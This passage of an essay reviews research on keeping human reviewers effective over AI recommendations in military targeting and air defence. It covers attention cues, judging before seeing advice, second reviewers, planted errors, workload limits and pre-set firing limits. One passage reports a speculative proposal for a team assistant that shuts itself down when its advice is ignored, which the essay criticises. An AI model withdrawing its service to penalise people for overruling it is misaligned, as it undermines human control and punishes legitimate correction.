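Some software directs a person's attention without recommending a decision. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested such a system with 25 students, most of them training as officers or cadets. Each student played a mission commander who protected a convoy with three drones, using several large screens. An eye-tracker followed their gaze on the main map. The software displayed a message or a flashing red box if the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone.

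Students who did their first trial without the cues scored better once they had them, while students who had the cues first did about equally well in both trials. Jei and colleagues think the cues may work best for people who already know the task. Practice could also explain the pattern. Suppose the cues add ten points and the experience of one trial adds another ten. Students who get the cues second will improve by 20 points, while those who get them first will gain ten points from practice and lose ten when the cues are removed.

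The cues did not significantly speed up students' first decision after an interruption, and 88% of students said they had not noticed any cues. That counts against the worry that alerts annoy people, but also makes it harder to explain how the cues helped.

This kind of aid remedies errors of omission. It can cue only the events its designers listed, and the experiment did not test what happens when it misses an event. A commander who relies on the flashing box might then be slower to notice it than one who never had the aid.

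### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, the recommendation cannot shape their first reading of the evidence, and they can compare it with their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two civilian experiments in which people judged a defendant's guilt from testimony. When the AI was wrong, people judged more accurately if they did so before seeing its assessment. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the smaller experiment, but the larger one found no significant difference.

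In September 2026, a civilian experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had a similar result. Trainees who planned a lesson response before seeing a misleading AI recommendation were less likely to copy it, in both their plan and their reasons for it. Trainees who saw the recommendation first did worse than a group with no AI.

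Judging first can also make people stubborn. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in which radiologists and cardiologists either made a diagnosis first or saw the AI's answer first. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but its errors misled them more. Some who judged first clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed. If it agreed, they could become too trusting of it later. In the accuracy model, judging first tends to raise both d and f, so it is most valuable where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

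In the aircraft surveys described earlier, participants always answered before they saw the advice. This may be one reason the West Point cadets followed so little of the wrong advice. Operators who see the recommendation first might do worse.

The method is hard to apply to software that searches for targets, because flagging a vehicle already amounts to recommending it. A force could mix unflagged vehicles into the same queue and hide the labels until the analyst has answered. If one in five images showed a vehicle the software considered harmless, analysts could no longer assume that every image showed a suspected target. They would also have a quarter more images to review, and would sometimes find a target the software had missed.

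### Making people stop and give a reason

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing functions to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Another example is requiring people to name an alternative explanation before they accept the obvious one.

The best-known test with AI is civilian. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people change the ingredients of meals with an AI's help. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. According to Romeo and Conti, all three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing explanations, and people did just as well when the advice was right. But people liked these designs less and found them more demanding, and the benefit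 was greatest for those who enjoy hard thinking. A military that chose interfaces by asking users which they preferred would probably choose one that led them to follow wrong advice more often.

A targeting screen could require the reviewer to state what else the object might be and which evidence rules that out. This is better than an empty box marked "reason", where a tired reviewer can paste the same sentence 200 times. The pasted reasons would make the reviewer appear responsible for each decision, even though they had learned nothing about the target. This could help make the reviewer a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

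Even a question that takes 30 seconds to answer adds more than eight hours of work over 1,000 targets. A force should ask for a reason for both approvals and rejections, or only for approvals if wrongful strikes are the main concern.

### Why two reviewers may be no better than one

Many proposals for safer targeting add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether that reviewer can catch what the first one missed.

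Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations and one reviewer catches 60. A second reviewer who is just as good and works independently would catch 60% of the remaining 40, leaving 16. But suppose the 60 errors are visible on the screen, for example because the image plainly shows a bus, while the other 40 come from old records whose age the screen does not display. A second reviewer looking at the same screen would miss the same 40, and so would a third or fourth. A less careful second reviewer who looks at a recent satellite image, and recognises only half of the outdated records, would leave 20 errors.

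Giving the reviewers different evidence matters more than having different people do the reviews. It also helps if the second reviewer does not know what the first decided, because a colleague's approval acts as another recommendation.

Splitting a fixed amount of time between two people is worthwhile only under these conditions. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors in 20 minutes and 45% in ten, two independent ten-minute checks would together catch about 70%. But two people who spend ten minutes on the same screen might catch little more than 45%, which is fewer than one reviewer would catch in 20 minutes.

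The machine can provide one of the independent opinions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. This worked better than the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person, because people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and ignored too much right advice. The second person often sided with the AI when it was right.

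If two people are each right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 91% of the time. The second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happens in 29% of cases. But if the first person and the AI rely on the same outdated database, they will agree on the wrong answer and nobody will consult the second person.

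### Practising with failures

A civilian experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005 supports Bainbridge's argument that people are bad at watching for rare events. People searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Errors in good targeting software are also rare, so reviewers may miss them for that reason alone.

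Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards shows the screener which ones were fictional. A military force could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, as a partial remedy for errors becoming too rare to notice, and measure how many each team catches. A planted target could end up in a real strike order, so the software would have to block it from leaving the review queue. People who expect more errors may also start rejecting more correct advice, which the same tests should measure.

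In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with the help of a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training later checked more of the information behind its diagnoses. But the researchers warned that such training might not be enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

The order in which people see an AI succeed and fail can affect how much they rely on it. In a civilian study that Romeo and Conti discuss, people who first saw an AI's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated it. A course should therefore present a block of failures early, to teach the crew what a failure looks like, and then mix successes and failures in roughly the proportion the crew will meet in the field.

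Crews also need to know when failures are likely. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told people in an unmanned-vehicle task how reliable the software would be in the next set of missions. When reliability was low, people who saw more of the software's reasoning rejected more of its wrong advice. When reliability was high, seeing more of the reasoning made no such difference, perhaps because people hardly looked at it. People can thus use error rates to decide whether to check the advice, and the displayed reasoning helps them only if they check.

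A briefing card for a vehicle detector might state that 90% of its alarms are correct in open desert by day, but only 55% in towns at dusk. Someone has to collect these numbers and keep them current, because crews would trust an outdated card, and that could be worse than having no card. The handlers Wood proposes could do this.

General knowledge of how AI works may also help. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that everyone involved needs a basic grasp of machine learning. In one example, a model inspects a large object in 30 images and is right about each one 95% of the time, so the chance of at least one mistake is almost 79%. Someone who understands this will not be surprised when a system with an excellent test score makes an error on most large objects. But the cadets' AI knowledge did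 not predict who followed wrong advice at West Point, so lectures are a poor substitute for practice with the actual system.

### Limits on workload, and the power to slow down

Better screens and training do little to help a reviewer who has 43 seconds per target. A force could limit how many targets one person reviews in a shift. At 20 minutes per target, the limit for a 12-hour shift without breaks would be 36.

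American medicine has had such a rule for decades. After reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers, Congress passed a law that limits each technician to examining 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that a technician has found normal. Managers can easily turn the 100-slide maximum into a quota, and the same could happen in a targeting cell. Nobody has published a test of a similar limit for military reviewers.

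A limit works only if someone has the authority to pause the queue when a commander wants more targets. That person's promotion should not depend on the number of strikes. The force could agree in advance on triggers for a pause, such as a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A commander could still override the pause by giving a reason and signing for it, which puts responsibility on the person who sets the pace. Urgent targets such as mobile launchers would need a separate and much smaller queue.

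Staff who look for civilian harm can draw on maps of schools and clinics, recent images, and reports from aid organisations, which provide independent evidence that a second reviewer of the same screen lacks. They are also more likely to notice a playground, because they start by asking who might be inside a building, while a targeting analyst asks whether it is military. No good measurement exists of how many wrongful strikes such teams prevent, partly because a strike that never happens leaves little trace. A force could find out by sending them a random half of its target files and comparing the results with those for the other half.

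Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, after-action reports on AI's successes and failures, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These proposals are reasonable, but boards can investigate only failures that someone has discovered. Random audits can find others. If auditors thoroughly check 200 randomly chosen approvals and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. They should also sample rejections to estimate how many correct recommendations reviewers are refusing.

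Audits and inquiries need logs that show the screen as the reviewer saw it, the age of each record, the time spent on the review, the software version, and who set the number of targets and the confidence threshold. An inquiry could then trace a wrongful strike to the integrator who removed a date from the screen or the commander who shortened the review. If the log contained only the final approval, the inquiry could trace the strike only to the officer who gave it.

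People do not necessarily decide more carefully when their decisions are recorded. Romeo and Conti report that in a civilian experiment with 93 people choosing job candidates, warning participants that the AI could make errors increased their checking, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. This differs from the earlier finding that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their accuracy. Perhaps people need to know what they will have to explain. Logs improve awareness only if someone studies them and tells the reviewers what they missed.

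### Systems that adapt to their users

Under adaptive autonomy, the division of work between person and machine changes with the situation. The machine might take over some tasks when the operator is overloaded and hand them back when things are calm, which could reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

In a 2009 laboratory study, Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser had people supervise several unmanned vehicles in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Software identified targets for them either all the time or only when they had begun to miss changes on the map. People did better with either kind of help than by hand, and they detected changes better and had a lower workload when the help was adaptive than when it was constant.

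Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a more ambitious system, in which a person and an AI learn from each other and the AI's authority rises or falls. They tested it in a computer simulation of planning for one invented strike on a city's air defences. No people took part. Equations stood in for the operator's trust, expertise and workload. In their example, the AI's authority changes at a rate of

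0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The final term is meant to restrain authority. At the starting values (trust 0.40, shared awareness 0.25, uncertainty 0.35), the result is +0.18, so authority rises. It would still rise very slightly if uncertainty were 1. With these weights, the final term can stop the rise only after trust or awareness has fallen.

This may help explain the simulation's outcome. Expertise and trust improved for about half an hour. Then trust collapsed too quickly for the controls to reduce the AI's authority gradually, and its authority dropped abruptly. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the balance is fragile under high uncertainty. The simulation is useful for finding such flaws in a design before anyone builds it. It cannot show how real officers would behave, because the researchers chose the rules for how trust rises and falls.

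Stadelmann and colleagues suggest "co-learning labs", training grounds where a team practises with its own AI system, including when the system fails. Cameras and other sensors record the exercise, and engineers use the data to adapt the system to the team. For example, a sergeant who leads rescue missions would learn which of the system's cues to doubt, while the system would be adapted to the information she tends to need. The labs would also produce records that testers and investigators could use.

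The proposal is plausible, but no field evidence supports it. The part that Stadelmann and colleagues call speculative gives each small team an assistant that might shut itself down if the team ignored its advice too often. Such a shutdown would be a mistake because it would punish people for overruling the machine even when the machine was wrong. A system tuned to one sergeant loses much of its value when she changes jobs, and each round of tuning can change the system's error rates, so the force would have to test it again.

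Maathuis and Cools cite the closest evidence from human participants, a test with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. Structured co-learning helped participants understand the robot better, but the teams did not necessarily perform better.

When a system changes its own role, the operator has one more thing to track. Confusion like that over Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 could become more common unless the system announces each mode change and waits for the operator to acknowledge it.

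### When the judgement has to come first

Some decisions leave no time for any of these measures. A missile flying at 800 metres a second that appears over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away will hit in about 31 seconds. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve the shot, the missile gets eight kilometres closer. Asking for a stated reason or a second opinion would leave no time to fire.

People can still exercise judgement over such a system, but they have to do it beforehand, by setting the limits within which it may fire, because they won't have time later. A captain might allow automatic fire only at objects that are faster than any airliner, heading for the ship and inside a certain sector, for the next two hours and for no more than six engagements. The minimum speed protects airliners, the time limit requires someone to reconsider, and the cap on engagements stops a fault from emptying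 the launchers.

Whether a ship should permit automatic fire depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft it expects. Suppose that during a heavy raid it expects ten missiles in an hour, and automatic fire would stop three more of them than a crew approving every shot. If 20 friendly aircraft are nearby, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being shot down by an error that the crew would have prevented, automatic fire would also shoot down an expected 0.002 aircraft. In a quiet week, with one missile expected every 1,000 hours and 100 friendly flights an hour, automatic fire at the same rates would stop 0.0003 more missiles an hour and shoot down 0.01 more aircraft. If a missile hit on the ship and the loss of an aircraft are equally bad, automatic fire would then do over 30 times as much harm as good.

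The same machine, with the same error rate, therefore deserves different permissions on different days, which is one lesson of the Patriot shootdowns.

Setting limits in advance shifts the need for situational awareness to the person who sets them. That person has to know about airliners, allied flight paths and how the system tends to behave, but has hours rather than seconds to find out. They also have to be reachable when conditions change, because a sensible limit may become reckless once a civilian air corridor reopens.

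The argument does not extend to buildings on a target list, where the commander usually sets the deadline.
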